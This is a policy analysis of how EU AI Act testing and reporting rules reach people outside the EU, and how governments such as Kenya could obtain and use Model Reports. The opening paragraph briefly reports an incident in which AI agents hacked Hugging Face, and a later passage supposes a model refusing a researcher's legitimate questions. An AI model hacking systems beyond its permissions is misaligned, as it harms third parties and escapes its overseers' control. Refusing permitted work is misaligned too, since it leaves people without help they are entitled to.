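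METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, later published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's request. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

The AI Office may also learn of such incidents through the Act's reporting rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident, but that the Act may not cover future ones. OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office. Signatories of the Code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know that their model was involved.

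### Who gets the test, the findings and the power to act

An external evaluation can lead a developer to fix a model, and it can give a regulator information about the model and grounds to intervene. People outside the EU may benefit from the fixes while their own governments get neither the information nor the power to intervene.

| Release | Does the Code require outside testing before people abroad use the model? | What the AI Office learns | What the AI Office can do |
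|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide on one day | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Receives the Model Report by launch, or an interim one | Order changes or restrict the model in the EU |
| In the EU later | No | Receives the same report, but after people abroad have started using the model | The same, once the model is in the EU |
| Only outside the EU | No | Mostly what the developer publishes | Very little |
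| Open weights that exclude the EU | No | What anyone can find by testing the weights | Act against companies that sell products built on the model in the EU |
| Only inside the company | No | Incident reports, if the duty applies | Disputed |

Signatories must give the AI Office the full text of the Model Report, except for anything that national security law requires them to remove. The Office receives the report in confidence, and Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

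The public may get much less. Under the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories must publish a summary of a Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They need not publish a summary if the model is exempt because it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one.

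System cards fill some of this gap, but the developer decides what goes into them. A regulator in Nairobi might learn from one that an outside firm tested a model's cyber abilities, but not how long the firm had or what it recommended. The Model Report must cover the evaluators' access and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which would help another expert judge how good the test was.

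The enforcement powers that Stan describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) apply only to the EU market, so the Commission cannot order a company to withdraw a model from Kenya, for example. If the Commission required a change to the model's weights, the company would probably make the change for users everywhere, but it could add a filter for EU users alone. If the Commission banned the model, Kenyans could still use it, though their government would at least have a warning.

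### Risks that EU testing may miss

The Act defines systemic risk partly by its "significant impact on the Union market". A developer can therefore comply without assessing how its model might affect people elsewhere. Evaluators might check whether a model refuses dangerous requests in English, French and German but not in Swahili. They might test it against industrial software common in European power stations but not against a mobile payment system that millions of Kenyans depend on.

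European tests are more useful outside the EU for some risks than for others. Pathogens cross borders and much of the world uses the same operating systems, so tests for biological and cyber risks should be useful almost anywhere. Manipulation depends far more on language, politics and local media, so a test with German volunteers would provide little evidence of how well a model could mislead voters in Indonesia.

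New versions could widen the gap. Suppose the developer retrains its tested model to speak better Hindi. The Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's life cycle rather than as a new model. If the developer offers the Hindi version only in India, the Code does not clearly require a new outside test.

If the developer also offers the Hindi version in Europe, it may be able to use the exemption for similarly safe models. The comparison with the original model relies on short benchmarks. If these are in English, the Hindi version could score the same as the original while being much better at persuading Hindi speakers. The developer would lose the exemption only if it knew of the difference or had other good reasons to expect more risk.

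Smaller models can also fall outside the EU's systemic-risk rules. Slaughter and May warn that a "student" model can learn many of a stronger model's abilities from its outputs with much less computing power. The Commission's guidelines do not count the computing power that went into the stronger model, so the student may stay below the threshold. The Commission could still classify it as a systemic risk, but only if it was on the EU market. A student model made for customers in one African or Asian country might not attract any regulator's attention.

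### Should the EU set tests for everyone else?

People outside the EU had no elected representatives voting on the AI Act, but they may still have to wait longer for a model or accept safeguards designed around European concerns. For example, a model could refuse a Nairobi researcher's legitimate questions about a local disease because European evaluators thought the answers too dangerous. Evaluators are also scarce, so the more time they spend on European priorities, the less they have for other countries' problems.

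Supporters of the EU rules can argue, largely correctly, that the testing itself makes people elsewhere safer without disadvantaging them. A worldwide release delay is harder to defend this way, because customers who would have accepted the risk also have to wait. Extra safeguards can also make a model less useful, though they may protect the same customers from attacks.

The objection is also weaker than it would be against a treaty or a trade sanction, because the EU does not require developers to treat customers outside Europe the same way as European ones. A company that found the delay too costly could launch outside the EU first. Kenya can still set its own rules and approve models that the EU restricts.

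A different institution would not necessarily give Kenyans more influence. Slaughter and May describe a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Independent technical experts would sit on its board, but the US federal government would supervise it, so Kenyans would have no more say over its tests than over the EU's.

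On balance, the objection supports giving other countries a say in what evaluators look for and access to the results, but it is a poor reason to reject tests that a developer can finish before its planned launch.

### How other governments could use the results

A government outside the EU could start by asking the developer for its Model Report. The confidentiality rules limit what the AI Office can do with the report, but the developer can share it if its agreements with the evaluators allow it. Even a country with a small market might succeed, because sending an existing report costs a company much less than running new tests. The government could make the report a condition for selling to ministries and public hospitals, and promise to keep it secret.

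A foreign regulator could also ask the AI Office directly for information. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have a suitable confidentiality agreement with it. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code wanted the Office to work closely with other jurisdictions, because it would receive unique information from companies' reports on how they manage risk. They also said the Office should respect trade secrets and watch for security risks.

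A regulator that obtained the report would need to check that local customers were getting the version the evaluators had tested, with the same safeguards. It could then spend its limited budget on what the European tests left out, such as local languages, payment systems and election rules. This would cost far less than a full evaluation.

Local researchers could do some of that work through the access the Code provides for after release. The Code does not reserve this access for Europeans, so a university in Nairobi could apply to test a model in Swahili, and the Kenyan government could pay for the researchers' time.

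The government would need its own powers to act on the findings. It could require developers to report serious incidents to it when they report them to the AI Office, and to explain any safeguard they offer only in Europe. It could also let its regulator suspend a model during an investigation. A large developer might leave a small market rather than accept such rules, so neighbouring countries would have more influence if they adopted the rules together.
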